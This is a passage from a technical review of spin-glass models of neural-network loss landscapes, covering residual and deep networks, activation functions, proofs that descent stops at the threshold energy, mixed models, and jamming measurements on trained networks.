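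Gradient descent can stall even when there are no poor minima. Kawaguchi proved that linear networks with three or more layers of weights have saddles where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. The smallest example has one weight per layer and the loss ½(w_1w_2w_3 − 1)². At the origin, both the gradient and the Hessian are zero because the lowest-order term after the constant is cubic. With two layers, the Hessian of the loss ½(w_1w_2 − 1)² has eigenvalues 1 and −1 at the origin.

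If all the weights start at 0.01 and follow the gradient continuously, the two-layer network takes about 4 units of time to raise its weights to 0.5, and the three-layer network takes about 98. In a short run, the three-layer network's plateau would look like a floor in the loss, which researchers could mistake for an energy gap.

### Residual networks and shorter paths

A residual network adds the input of each layer to that layer's output, so a signal can skip layers. Littwin and Wolf (2016) kept the structure of the 2014 derivation but applied it to these networks. Paths now have different lengths, and the result is a mixed model. For H layers of weights it is

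$$\mathcal L(w)=\sum_{r}\frac{\epsilon_r}{N^{(r-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_r}X_{i_1\dots i_r}w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_r},\qquad \epsilon_r\propto\binom{H-1}{r-1}\beta^{\,r}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose the layers a path goes through, and β grows with the scale of the weights. In a deep network, nearly all the variance comes from terms whose degree r is close to Hβ/(1 + β). With a common choice of starting weights, β equals the probability that a unit is active. If that probability is one half, the dominant paths pass through only about a third of the layers.

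Littwin and Wolf proved that any such mixture has fewer critical points of low index, on average and to exponential order, than the pure model of degree H. The growth rate of the mean count is

$$\tfrac12\log x-\frac{x-1}{x+1},\qquad x=\frac{\sum_r\epsilon_r^2\,r(r-1)}{\sum_r\epsilon_r^2\,r}.$$

The number x is a weighted average of r − 1, so it cannot exceed H − 1. The growth rate increases with x, so it is highest for a pure model, which has x = H − 1.

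They did not calculate the gap, but it can be estimated from the pure model. With 100 layers and β = 0.1, most of the variance comes from terms of degree 8 to 12. If the mixture behaves like a pure model of degree 10, the gap is about 11 per cent of the depth of the ground state, compared with 27 per cent for an ordinary network of 100 layers. This estimate is rough because descent can behave differently in mixed and pure models.

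Their count leaves out the linear term, r = 1, which comes from paths that skip every layer they can. This term is a magnetic field of the kind that Chaudhari and Soatto added by hand. Fyodorov's condition for a single minimum becomes

$$\epsilon_1^2>\sum_{r\ge3}r(r-2)\,\epsilon_r^2 .$$

With ten layers and β = 0.1, the left side is about twice the right, so skip connections alone would remove all the poor minima. At β = 0.5, the linear term is far too weak to do this.

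Littwin and Wolf argue that β increases during training, which relaxes the fixed norm that A7p assumes. They observed the weight norm growing steadily in a small residual network. As β increases, longer paths matter more and the landscape acquires more low-index critical points, but Littwin and Wolf expect the loss to be low by then. They support this with an analysis of single gradient steps, which does not show how low the loss gets before the landscape becomes rough.

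### Depth with a fixed number of weights

Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, accept all the assumptions and ask why deep networks are easier to train than shallow ones. They hold the number of weights fixed while adding layers, so each layer has to become narrower. If the input and hidden layers all have width N, the number of weights is (H − 1)N² + N, and the spin glass has N spins. (Their formula for N has a sign error and gives 10.5 for the 10-10-10-1 network.)

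They give the number of critical points as

$$\frac{(H-1)^N-1}{H-2}.$$

This is an exact count of the complex solutions of the critical-point equations, with σ and −σ counted as one. Most of these solutions are not real weight settings. For the small network the formula gives 1,023, whereas Auffinger and colleagues' result for real critical points gives about 160 pairs on average. The number of real critical points grows only like $(H-1)^{N/2}$, but it too first rises as layers are added, because the polynomial's degree goes up, and then falls, because the number of spins goes down. For large networks the peak is at about eight layers of weights. Becker and colleagues conclude that very deep networks are easier to optimise because fewer critical points can trap the optimiser.

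Most critical points are saddles, however, and descent escapes them. The table applies the pure model's formulas to networks with 100,000 weights, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially.

| Layers of weights | Spins | Critical points | Minima | Gap as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 223 | 10³⁴ | about 20 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 158 | 10⁴⁸ | 10⁶ | 5.3% |
| 10 | 105 | 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 11.1% |
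| 100 | 32 | 10³² | 10¹⁸ | 27.1% |

The number of minima rises with depth up to about 42 layers. The energy gap grows with every added layer, so a descent that stops at the threshold leaves more loss remaining. By this measure, depth makes a network harder to optimise, the opposite of what Becker and colleagues conclude from the same Hamiltonian.

They also argue that the minima of deeper networks lie closer together. Their evidence is that an upper bound on the mean number of nearby pairs of minima rises with depth, but this does not show that the number itself rises.

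Their third result concerns the width of minima, which the counting theorems don't address. They estimate a minimum's volume from the curvatures at its lowest point and find that lower minima are narrower. For three layers, a minimum at the ground state is, by this estimate, about 1.3 per cent narrower in each direction than one at the threshold. The deepest minima would have to be wider to make up for their small number, so this result favours descent ending near the threshold. However, the curvature at the bottom is only a guide to the size of the full basin from which descent reaches a minimum.

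Becker and colleagues add that the loss of width becomes less severe with depth at a fixed number of weights. This is true for a given drop in energy per spin, because deeper networks have fewer spins. But over the whole band, which widens with depth, the loss is greater for ten layers (about 9 per cent in each direction) than for three.

To test their conclusions, they trained networks with 726 weights on ten standard data sets, using either two hidden layers of 22 units or six of 11. (They print 22 units per layer for both networks, but the six-layer network has 726 weights only with 11.) The minima of the deeper networks were closer together, and their width depended less on their loss. The experiments did not test the prediction about the gap, because they did not count critical points or compare the final losses with the global minimum.

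### Other activation functions

The 2014 derivation works only for ReLUs, which are common but not universal. Baskerville and colleagues first posted their paper in 2020, and they considered this restriction more serious than it looks. Gaussian inputs and independence are standard simplifying assumptions, and a model that makes them may still capture some features of real networks. But if the spin-glass picture explains anything about training, it has to hold for every activation function that works in practice.

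They approximate the activation function by straight pieces, each of the form αx + b. The slopes α take the place of the ReLU's zeros and ones. The constants b enter at hidden units and pass only through the later layers, so they produce products with fewer weights and no input. After assumptions like those of 2014, with a random choice of piece in place of the coin flip, the output is

$$g(w)=N^{(H-1)/2}\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SG}}(w)+\sum_{\ell=1}^{H}\rho'_\ell\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\Big)^{H-\ell}.$$

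The first term is a constant times $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SG}}$, the spin-glass energy from the 2014 derivation. The second term is deterministic, and its coefficients ρ′_ℓ are the only place where the activation function appears. These coefficients are all zero for a ReLU.

Baskerville and colleagues also allow networks with several outputs and a cross-entropy loss. They first approximate the cross-entropy by the largest output minus the output for the correct class, which is reasonable when the network is confident. They then choose the position of the largest output at random, independently of the data, which makes the loss linear. As with the hinge loss, the simplified loss no longer has a lower bound of zero.

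Their main theorem gives the same complexity as for ReLUs, with the same E_0 and E_∞, so the gap does not change. The activation function affects only factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. The layers become less distinct, because the extra term can shift the index by up to two. Below −N·E_1, where the pure model has only minima, their result also allows saddles of index 1 and 2.

They think this result strengthens the case for the 2014 paper, because the band of minima does not depend on the ReLU. They also think it exposes a limit. The choice of activation function can make a large difference to how well a real network trains, but the leading-order complexity is the same whichever function is used, so an account of training based on this complexity cannot explain why one works better than another.

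The theorem does not account for how large the extra term can become. Baskerville and colleagues calculate its size only at a point where all weights but one are zero, and it is negligible there. It is also small at most other points of the sphere, but not where all the weights are equal. With four layers and the weights all equal to 1 or all equal to −1, its leading part is ±ρ′_1N³, while the spin-glass term's lowest value is only of order N^2.5. Unless ρ′_1 is zero, one of the two signs therefore puts the output far below the supposed ground state, and the theorem cannot hold below −N·E_0 in this case. The count of critical points elsewhere on the sphere may well be right, but the global minimum can lie far below the band, and the gap then depends on the activation function after all.

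Baskerville and colleagues consider the independence of path activity the weakest assumption, since a unit's input determines which straight piece of the activation function applies. Their measurements on ReLU networks had given it mixed support, and they repeated the measurements with HardTanh, a function with three straight pieces that levels off at both ends. The share of inputs falling on a given piece varied little from unit to unit when the weights were random, but varied more after training. The assumption is therefore least accurate near the minima that training reaches, where the analogy most depends on it.

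They were less worried about Gaussian inputs. In some comparisons, replacing handwritten digits with Gaussian noise hardly changed the pattern of activity. But similar activity does not justify assumption A6u, which gives each path a separate input. They suggested treating the dependence between activity and data as a small correction and repeating the calculation with it included. Baskerville's 2023 thesis, *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, still requires the original kind of assumptions for this analysis.

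## Whether descent stops at the threshold: predictions and proofs, 1993 to 2026

Every version of the derivation that keeps the energy gap relies on descent stopping at the threshold. If it does, an optimiser on the spherical model misses 1.4 per cent of the available depth for p = 3 and 11 per cent for p = 10, and restarting from another random point does not help. Counting critical points cannot establish that descent stops there, because the counts do not show which minima it reaches. Physicists derived the stopping point from the equations of motion in 1993, and a proof for one kind of noisy descent followed thirty years later.

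### The prediction of 1993

Cugliandolo and Kurchan (1993), in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*, studied Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise:

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial\sigma_i}-\mu(t)\,\sigma_i+\eta_i(t).$$

The term with μ keeps the spins on the sphere, and the temperature T sets the strength of the noise η. At T = 0 this is plain gradient descent.

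They let N go to infinity before looking at long times. In that limit, two functions describe the whole evolution. One is the correlation C(t, t′), the overlap between the configurations at times t and t′. The other is the response, which measures how much a small push at time t′ still affects the spins at time t. The two functions satisfy a closed pair of equations, the dynamical mean-field equations, in which the individual coefficients J no longer appear.

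In Cugliandolo and Kurchan's solution, a system at low temperature that starts from a point unrelated to the coefficients approaches the threshold and goes no lower. In the limit of zero temperature, its final energy is −N·E_∞, once their value is multiplied by √2 to account for their using half the variance.

The system never settles down on the way. Over short intervals the correlation falls to a plateau q, and after that it decays as

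$$C(t,t')\approx q\left(\frac{t'}{t}\right)^{\nu}.$$

The correlation depends only on the ratio of the two times, so a system that has run ten times as long takes ten times as long to lose the same amount of correlation. Physicists call this ageing. The system still moves away from every configuration it has visited, so it is not in a minimum. It slows down because it runs out of directions that lower its energy.

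Folena, Manacorda and Zamponi (2022), in *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems*, give a short argument for the rate. Let Δ be the energy per spin above the threshold. The lower edge of the semicircle of curvatures is then below zero by an amount proportional to Δ, and the density near the edge grows like a square root, so the fraction of descending directions is proportional to Δ^(3/2). If the gradient keeps turning at random relative to the Hessian's eigenvectors, the time it takes to find a descending direction is proportional to Δ^(−3/2). This gives

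$$\Delta(t)\propto t^{-2/3},$$

and reducing the excess energy to a tenth takes about 32 times as long.

The argument depends on the Hessian's eigenvectors turning randomly. When p = 2, they are the eigenvectors of the matrix M and never turn, and the excess energy falls like 1/t. For p = 3, Folena and Zamponi (2023), in *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses*, solved the equations numerically for descent without noise and found an exponent of 0.666.

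The prediction holds only for times that do not grow with N. A finite system with some noise eventually reaches equilibrium, and at low temperature its equilibrium energy is close to the ground-state energy. But reaching equilibrium takes far too long to be useful for optimisation. *On the Spectral Gap of Spherical Spin Glass Dynamics* (2016) proves that every pure model with p ≥ 3 has a low-temperature glass phase in which the relaxation time grows exponentially with N.

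### How high the barriers are

Choromanska and colleagues gave a different reason why descent misses the ground state, a barrier between the other minima and the global one. The barrier they state would approach 0.024N for minima near the threshold, but the layers do not imply a climb that high. Saddles of index 1 are improbable below −N·E_1, so the layers imply only that leaving a minimum at energy −N·e, with e greater than E_1, takes a climb of at least N(e − E_1). For p = 3, this lower bound is at most 0.004N, at the ground state, and it is zero for minima above −1.653N, which are almost all of them.

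Comparing the numbers of saddles and minima also gives a lower bound on the climb needed to escape most minima. The part of the sphere with energy below some level −N·u may consist of separate pieces. Two pieces can only be joined through a saddle of index 1 below that level, and each saddle joins at most two. If these saddles are exponentially fewer than the minima at a lower energy −N·e, nearly all of those minima lie in separate pieces, and a path out of such a piece must climb at least N(e − u) from the minimum. For p = 3 and a typical minimum halfway between the threshold and the ground state, the complexity formulas give a climb of at least 0.0017N. With 1,000 spins that is 1.7 units of energy, compared with a total depth of 1,657.

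This lower bound shrinks to zero for minima at the threshold. That fits Cugliandolo and Kurchan's account, in which barriers proportional to N separate the minima below the threshold and disappear as the energy approaches it.

But a barrier obstructs a descent only once it is in the wrong basin. A random starting point has an energy near zero, far above every minimum in the band, and some starting points must lead down to the ground state. Barriers therefore cannot explain why a typical descent does not reach it. Mathematicians have found an explanation that concerns algorithms and does not use barrier heights.

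### A walk from the centre of the sphere

Subag showed that one algorithm does reach the threshold. The covariance of the energies at two points is N·ξ(R), where R is their overlap. A pure model has ξ(t) = t^p, and a mixed model has a weighted sum of such powers.

The algorithm in Subag (2018), *Following the Ground-States of Full-RSB Spherical Spin Glasses*, starts at the centre of the sphere, where the energy is zero, and walks outwards in k steps of length √(N/k). At each step it computes the Hessian in the directions perpendicular to the current position and picks a direction in which the energy curves downwards most strongly. It then moves along that direction or its opposite, whichever does not slope uphill. Because each step is perpendicular to the current position, the squared step lengths add up to N, and the walk ends exactly on the sphere.

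At a squared distance of qN from the centre, the Hessian's eigenvalues fill a semicircle of radius $2\sqrt{\xi''(q)}$ around zero. A step of squared length N·dq along the lowest eigenvector therefore lowers the energy by about $N\sqrt{\xi''(q)}\,dq$, and the whole walk reaches

$$-N\int_0^1\sqrt{\xi''(q)}\;dq .$$

For a pure model ξ″(q) = p(p−1)q^(p−2), and the integral is

$$\sqrt{p(p-1)}\int_0^1 q^{(p-2)/2}\,dq=\frac{2\sqrt{p(p-1)}}{p}=2\sqrt{\frac{p-1}{p}}=E_\infty .$$

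The walk ends at the threshold, although its design does not involve critical points on the sphere. It takes a number of operations proportional to N^p, about the same as the number of coefficients.

Subag also proved that the walk reaches the ground state whenever $1/\sqrt{\xi''(q)}$ is a concave function of q. Pure models with p ≥ 3 fail this condition. A mixture of quadratic and quartic terms meets it if the quadratic terms supply at least 12/13 of the variance. The walk can therefore reach the ground state, leaving no energy gap, even in some random landscapes with many critical points.

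### Why stable algorithms cannot go lower

The reason is how near-optimal points are arranged on the sphere. In a pure model with p ≥ 3, the deepest minima are almost at right angles. Two points with energies close enough to the ground state are either near the same minimum, with an overlap near 1, or near different ones, with an overlap near 0 (or, for even p, sometimes near −1). The absence of overlaps in between is called the overlap gap property.

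Suppose that an algorithm always finds such deep points and that its output changes only slightly when the coefficients change slightly. Take two independent sets of coefficients, J and J′, and turn one gradually into the other:

$$J_s=\cos(s)\,J+\sin(s)\,J',\qquad 0\le s\le \tfrac{\pi}{2}.$$

Every landscape along the path has the same statistics as the first. We run the algorithm on each one and compare its output with the output for J. The overlap is 1 at the start and about 0 at the end, when the two landscapes are unrelated. Since the output changes gradually, the overlap passes through every value in between. But deep points of two different landscapes in this family also cannot have an overlap in the gap, so at some s the algorithm must have returned a point that was not deep.

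The comparison of two outputs shows that stable algorithms miss the ground state by a fixed amount per spin, but it does not locate the energy where they stop. Brice Huang and Mark Sellke found the exact limit in 2021 for even p, and later for odd p too. Instead of two outputs they compared many, from a family of correlated landscapes related to one another like the leaves of a tree. Sellke (2023), in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics*, states the result for Lipschitz algorithms. An algorithm is Lipschitz if changing the list of coefficients by a distance d moves the output by at most L·d, where L does not grow with N. For any η > 0, the probability that such an algorithm reaches an energy below

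$$-N\left(\int_0^1\sqrt{\xi''(t)}\,dt+\eta\right)$$

is exponentially small in N. (Sellke looks for maxima, so the signs here are reversed.) This is the same integral as for Subag's walk. In pure models no Lipschitz algorithm can get below the threshold.

Gradient descent with a fixed step size and a fixed number of steps is Lipschitz, because each step magnifies a change in the coefficients by at most a constant factor. If the number of steps grows with N, the total magnification can grow too, and the theorem no longer applies. An exhaustive search finds the ground state, but its output is unstable because many minima have almost the same energy. A slight change in the coefficients can make a different minimum the lowest, which moves the output to a point at right angles to the old one.

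Folena and Zamponi describe the integral as the lowest energy that any algorithm can reach in time polynomial in N. Nobody has proved this, because a polynomial-time algorithm need not be stable.

In 2025, Huang and Sellke's *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* extended the argument to algorithms whose output is a polynomial in the coefficients. For a model with spins of ±1 and two spins per term, they proved that a polynomial whose degree grows more slowly than N has a vanishing chance of finding a local minimum that is stable by a fixed margin. Earlier results of this type had ruled out only polynomials that succeed almost every time. They also proved that, in spherical models without an external field, Langevin dynamics does not find stable minima in a time independent of N. In a pure model, every minimum below the threshold is stable in this sense, because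 its whole semicircle of curvatures is above zero.

### A proof for noisy descent

The limit on Lipschitz algorithms gives a bound on how far descent can go. Sellke's 2023 paper also proves that Langevin dynamics reaches the threshold in pure models, as Cugliandolo and Kurchan predicted.

The first half of the proof shows that the energy keeps falling until the system reaches an approximate local minimum. Where the gradient is large, following it downhill lowers the energy. Near a saddle the gradient is small, but noise pushes the system slightly along each descending direction, and the displacement then grows exponentially. Within a time of order 1/β, where β is the inverse temperature, the energy falls by at least N/β. Replacing the landscape by its quadratic approximation introduces an error of order N/β^(3/2), which is smaller than this drop at low temperature. This part of the argument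 uses almost no property of spin glasses except smoothness.

In a pure model the energy determines the curvatures, so every approximate local minimum lies at or below the threshold, up to a small error. Sellke concludes that, at a low enough temperature, the energy falls below −N(E_∞ − η) within a time that does not depend on N and stays there until a time of order $e^{cN}$, where c is a small constant. This holds for every starting point, even one chosen with full knowledge of the coefficients.

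The second half shows that the system does not go lower. Sellke approximates Langevin dynamics by a Lipschitz algorithm and applies the limit above. The argument works only for times that do not grow with N, and only if the starting point is independent of the coefficients. Independence is necessary because a system that starts at the ground state with very little noise stays near it.

Plain gradient descent, which has no noise, has not been proved to get near the threshold in a time independent of N. Sellke could not show this because, in Sellke's units, running Langevin dynamics for a time T corresponds to running gradient descent for a time βT, which becomes infinite as the temperature goes to zero. The numerical solutions of the mean-field equations leave little doubt that gradient descent does this.

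The table sets out what is proved for pure models with p ≥ 3.

| Method | Proved to reach the threshold | Proved not to go below it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-temperature Langevin dynamics, time independent of N | Yes | Yes, if the start is independent of the coefficients |
| Low-temperature Langevin dynamics, time growing with N, up to $e^{cN}$ | Yes | No |
| Gradient descent, time independent of N | No | Yes, if the start is independent of the coefficients |
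| Gradient descent, run until the gradient vanishes | No | No |
| Polynomial-time algorithms in general | Yes, by Subag's walk | No |

The table does not include SGD. SGD's noise comes from the choice of training examples and depends on the current weights, unlike the noise in Langevin dynamics, which is equally strong in every direction.

The proof extends to models in which each group of spins has its own sphere and every term takes a fixed number of spins from each group. Sagun and colleagues simulated a three-group model of this kind, so the stopping point, like the band, does not depend on reusing the same weights in every layer.

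### Mixed models, where the starting point matters

Residual networks lead to mixed models in Littwin and Wolf's derivation, and for these the two halves of Sellke's proof give different energies. The reason is the curvature of the sphere. In a pure model, the shift of the Hessian's eigenvalues is p times the energy, with the sign reversed. In a model with cubic and quartic terms, it is

$$\mu=-\frac{3H_3+4H_4}{N},$$

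where H_3 and H_4 are the energies of the two kinds of terms. Two critical points with the same total energy can divide it differently between the two, and then one may be a minimum and the other a saddle with many descending directions.

Minima whose lowest curvature is zero, which physicists call marginal, exist only at the threshold in a pure model, but over a range of energies in a mixed model. In a mixed model, the threshold is the energy at which the most common critical points change from saddles to minima, and there is no obvious reason for descent to stop there.

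Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, studied a model in which cubic and quartic terms each contribute half the variance. The total variance is N, so their energies need no conversion. They took starting configurations from equilibrium at a temperature T, with infinite T corresponding to a random start, then switched off the noise and solved the mean-field equations for the descent.

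From high starting temperatures, the energy approached the threshold at −1.6905N, and the excess decayed with an exponent of 0.66 ± 0.01. From lower starting temperatures, the energy fell below the threshold, and the system kept a lasting overlap with its starting configuration. In an approximate solution, this effect begins at T ≈ 0.91. In the pure cubic model, by contrast, the energy never fell below the threshold when the starting temperature was above the point where equilibration becomes exponentially slow.

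For the mixed model that temperature is 0.805, so there is a range of temperatures at which an optimiser can prepare a better starting point in a reasonable time. Slow cooling before the final descent, as in simulated annealing, helps in the mixed model but not in the pure one. The equilibrium energy at temperature T is −N/T, so a starting point prepared at T = 0.805 has energy −1.24N before the descent begins.

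If the preparation time does not grow with N, the Lipschitz limit applies to the preparation and the descent together, which restricts how much a better start can help. For this model the integral of √ξ″ is 1.6995, and the complexity formula gives a ground-state energy of −1.733N. A better start can therefore gain at most 0.009 per spin, about a fifth of the gap between the threshold and the ground state.

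These results came from equations for infinite N. Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2020), in *Gradient descent dynamics in the mixed p-spin spherical model*, checked them by simulating a mixture of quadratic and cubic terms with up to 32,768 spins. Storing every cubic coefficient for a system that large is impractical, so they kept a random fraction of the terms and strengthened them to compensate. To start from equilibrium without slow cooling, they used planting, which means choosing a configuration first and then drawing coefficients that make it typical of equilibrium. The largest systems followed the equations closely. In systems of 2,000 and 4,000 spins, the energy of the final minimum depended on the starting temperature in the mixed model, with a recognisable onset that was absent from the pure cubic model.

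### Random starts that stop above the threshold

Folena and Zamponi then questioned whether descent from a random start reaches the threshold in a mixed model. They combined quadratic or cubic terms with terms of a higher degree s, up to s = 13, and solved the equations for plain gradient descent up to a time of 1,500. The extrapolated final energies lay above the threshold, by an amount that increased with the difference between the two degrees. The final configurations were still marginal and seemed to keep some overlap with the random start. This suggests that there may be no finite onset temperature and that the effect was too small to notice in the model with cubic and quartic terms.

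The extrapolation matters a great deal because mixed models also converge more slowly. For cubic terms combined with terms of degree 13, the exponent of the energy decay was 0.41 instead of 0.67, so reducing the excess energy to a tenth takes about 275 times as long. Folena and Zamponi accept that the behaviour could change at later times. But they also argue, without relying on extrapolation, that descent cannot reach the threshold for large s, because the standard formula puts it below the ground state.

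Jaron Kent-Dobias proposed a different stopping point in *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems*. The proposal is based on the shape of the level sets, measured by the Euler characteristic. This number is large and negative for a surface with many holes and large and positive for one that consists of many separate sphere-like pieces. Its average changes sign at what Kent-Dobias calls the shattering energy. With unit variance, this is −N·E_sh, where

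$$E_{\mathrm{sh}}=2\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\xi'(1)}} .$$

Here ξ′(1) is the average degree of the terms, weighted by their share of the variance. The formula is the pure-model threshold formula with p replaced by this average, so the two energies agree in pure models. In mixed models the shattering energy is higher.

The table compares the candidate energies per spin for three models, calculated from these formulas at unit variance.

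| Share of variance | Shattering | Threshold | Lipschitz limit | Ground state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cubic | −1.633 | −1.633 | −1.633 | −1.657 |
| Half cubic, half quartic | −1.6903 | −1.6905 | −1.6995 | −1.733 |
| 80% cubic, 20% degree 10 | −1.758 | −1.797 | −1.821 | −1.835 |

In the second model, the shattering energy and the threshold differ by only 0.0002, which was too small to detect in the 2019 work. The third is one of the models that Folena and Zamponi examined. If descent stops at the shattering energy there, it ends 0.077 per spin above the ground state, twice the gap at the threshold.

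Kent-Dobias compared the proposal with Folena and Zamponi's data and called the evidence inconclusive. Folena and Zamponi had extrapolated their results in two ways, and the two estimates differ from each other about as much as they differ from the shattering energy.

### Work since 2025

Recent numerical work has mostly been about memory of the starting point. In *Strong ergodicity breaking in dynamical mean-field equations for mixed p-spin glasses* (2025), Citro and Ricci-Tersenghi solved the equations with a new method and reported "solid evidence" that mixed models keep a lasting memory of earlier configurations.

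*Numerical renormalization of glassy dynamics* (2025) reports a sharp transition in every mixed model examined, including the one with equal shares of cubic and quartic terms. Above an upper critical starting temperature, the system loses its memory as Cugliandolo and Kurchan described, and below it some memory remains. Pure models have no such transition. The result supports the finite onset temperature of 2019 and goes against Folena and Zamponi's suggestion that even a random start leaves a permanent trace. It does not remove their objection for large s, where the predicted threshold is below the ground state.

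Dembo and Subag (2025), in *Dynamics for spherical spin glasses*, rigorously derived the equations for mixed models with starting configurations drawn from equilibrium, the case in which descent can go below the threshold. The derivation does not show how the equations behave at long times, and no one has found a formula for the final energy in mixed models that fits all the numerical results.

Longer numerical solutions of these equations would help decide between the candidates, and *DYNAMITE* (2026) is a high-performance program for computing them. The most informative models would be those with widely separated degrees, such as the 80/20 mixture in the table, whose shattering energy and threshold differ by 0.039 per spin.

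## Measurements on trained networks, 2016 to 2026

The theorems about where descent stops apply to spin glasses, so only measurements can show whether trained networks behave the same way. Researchers have tested four predictions drawn from the analogy. Training should stall at a loss above the global minimum. The weights should age, moving more slowly the longer training has run. The distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues should be a semicircle, and deep minima should be separated by regions of higher loss. Most of these predictions fail for networks large enough to fit their training data. Smaller networks look more like glasses, though not exactly like the spherical model.

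### Fitting random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) reported that standard image networks reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 even when its labels were replaced with random ones. Random labels are the nearest equivalent in a network to the random coefficients of a spin glass, which have no pattern to guide a search. If disorder alone were enough to stop training above the minimum loss, it should have done so in this experiment.

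Zero training error means that the network classifies every example correctly, which is not the same as zero loss. Cross-entropy stays positive even for correct answers and approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, avoided this problem by using the quadratic hinge loss,

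$$\ell=\tfrac12\max(0,\Delta)^2,\qquad \Delta=\epsilon-y f(x),$$

where f(x) is the network's output, y = ±1 is the label and ε is a margin. An example is unsatisfied if Δ is positive. When the output has the right sign and exceeds the margin for every example, the loss is exactly zero and training stops.

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, trained networks with six hidden layers to separate even from odd digits in 60,000 MNIST images, using the same kind of loss with ε = 1. The loss is 0.5 when all weights are zero. In networks with more than about 11,000 weights, it fell to around 10⁻¹⁰, although some starting weights led to much worse results. A spin glass with p = 7, the number of weight layers here, has a gap of about 8 per cent of the ground state's depth. An output 8 per cent short of its target would give a loss of about 0.003. The comparison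 is loose because the 2014 derivation does not cover this loss, but 10⁻¹⁰ is more than seven orders of magnitude smaller than 0.003.

### Where fitting begins to fail

Geiger and colleagues looked for the size below which a network can no longer fit all its training examples. They compared this threshold to jamming in a box of repulsive particles. At low density, the particles can all avoid touching and the energy is zero. Above a critical density, some of them have to overlap and the energy is positive. The weights correspond to the particles' positions, an unsatisfied example to two overlapping particles, and the number of examples per weight to the density.

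In one experiment, ReLU networks with about 8,000 weights were trained on random inputs with random labels. With fewer than 2.8 examples per weight, the loss reached zero. With more than 2.9, it stayed positive, and the number of unsatisfied examples jumped from zero to about 0.75 per weight. Between the two values, training had not converged after ten million steps. The transition occurred at nearly the same ratio in networks with two, three and five hidden layers. Over the corresponding values of p, the spin-glass gap grows from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent of the energy depth, so by analogy one would expect deeper networks to have more trouble fitting the examples.

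The Hessian explains why large networks do not get stuck. Let M be the number of weights, P the number of examples and U the number of unsatisfied examples. Differentiating the hinge loss twice gives

$$\nabla^2\mathcal L=\underbrace{\frac1P\sum_{\mu}\nabla\Delta_\mu\nabla\Delta_\mu^{\top}}_{A}+\underbrace{\frac1P\sum_{\mu}\Delta_\mu\nabla^2\Delta_\mu}_{B},$$

where both sums run over the unsatisfied examples. Each example contributes upward curvature to A in only one direction, so A is zero in at least M − U directions. B curves downwards in some fraction C_0 of all directions. If M − U and C_0M add up to more than M, the two sets of directions must overlap, and the loss then has a way down. A minimum with positive loss therefore needs U ≥ C_0M. Since U cannot exceed P, no such minimum exists once M is larger than P/C_0.

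For ReLU networks, Geiger and colleagues found that C_0 is about one half. However, the loss of these networks also has kinks, which can block a descent that the Hessian would allow. They measured kinks in 21 to 25 per cent of directions, which weakens the guarantee to M > 4P. In a network with 5,000 weights and 1,000 examples, for instance, A is zero in at least 4,000 directions and B curves downwards in 2,500, so the overlap has at least 1,500 dimensions. Kinks can block about 1,250 of these, which leaves at least 250 directions of descent. The guarantee is very conservative, since networks in the experiment fitted more than ten times as many examples per weight as it covers.

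The argument also shows where the analogy fails. In the spin glass, the upward curvature at a minimum comes from the sphere and acts in every direction, whereas in a network with a hinge loss it comes from the unsatisfied examples, which are too few to constrain thousands of weights. The 2014 derivation replaced the hinge loss with a linear function, for which A is zero, and so removed the term that makes the number of examples matter.

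Geiger and colleagues measured C_0 and supported its value with a non-rigorous argument for random data. In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (2018), Spigler, Geiger and colleagues list cases where this argument fails. If the starting weights leave a whole layer inactive, the output does not respond to most of the weights, and M overstates how many directions the network can use. Narrow layers can have a similar effect. The argument also fails if two identical inputs have different labels, because no network can fit both labels.

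Networks above the transition therefore usually have no energy gap left. Below it a gap is possible, but the final loss gives only an upper limit on its size, because the global minimum may itself have a positive loss. Geiger and colleagues suspect that small networks do get trapped in local minima, since the location of the transition depends somewhat on the optimiser, the batch size and the learning rate. If one method fits all the examples and another does not at the same network size, the global minimum must have zero loss, and the less successful method has stopped above it. This gap would be real, but it would differ somewhat from the one in the pure spin glass, where gradient descent, Langevin dynamics and Subag's walk should all stop at the same energy.

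Classifying MNIST digits as even or odd required a much smaller network than fitting random labels, and the required size grew more slowly with the number of images. Geiger and colleagues could not tell whether that size would eventually level off.

Spigler and colleagues also measured performance on new images, which is relevant to the claim that the global minimum is not worth finding because it overfits. As they enlarged a network with five hidden layers, its test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at the transition, and then slowly fell again. At the transition, the network was only just large enough to fit its training set. Overfitting was worst there, and stopping the training early removed the peak. Beyond the transition, descent reaches a global minimum, and larger networks do better on new data.

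### Bad minima built by hand

These results do not rule out bad minima in large networks. In *Local minima in training of neural networks*, Swirszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu built data sets that produce bad minima. Their most elaborate example has ten points in the plane and a network with two hidden sigmoid units, which are smooth, unlike ReLUs. A given setting of the weights is rarely a minimum for random data, so they fixed the weights and moved the data points to shrink the gradient. At the resulting minimum, all nine eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, the loss is 0.578, and the network classifies 40 per cent of the points correctly. With different weights, the same network has a loss of 0.382 and classifies 80 per cent correctly.

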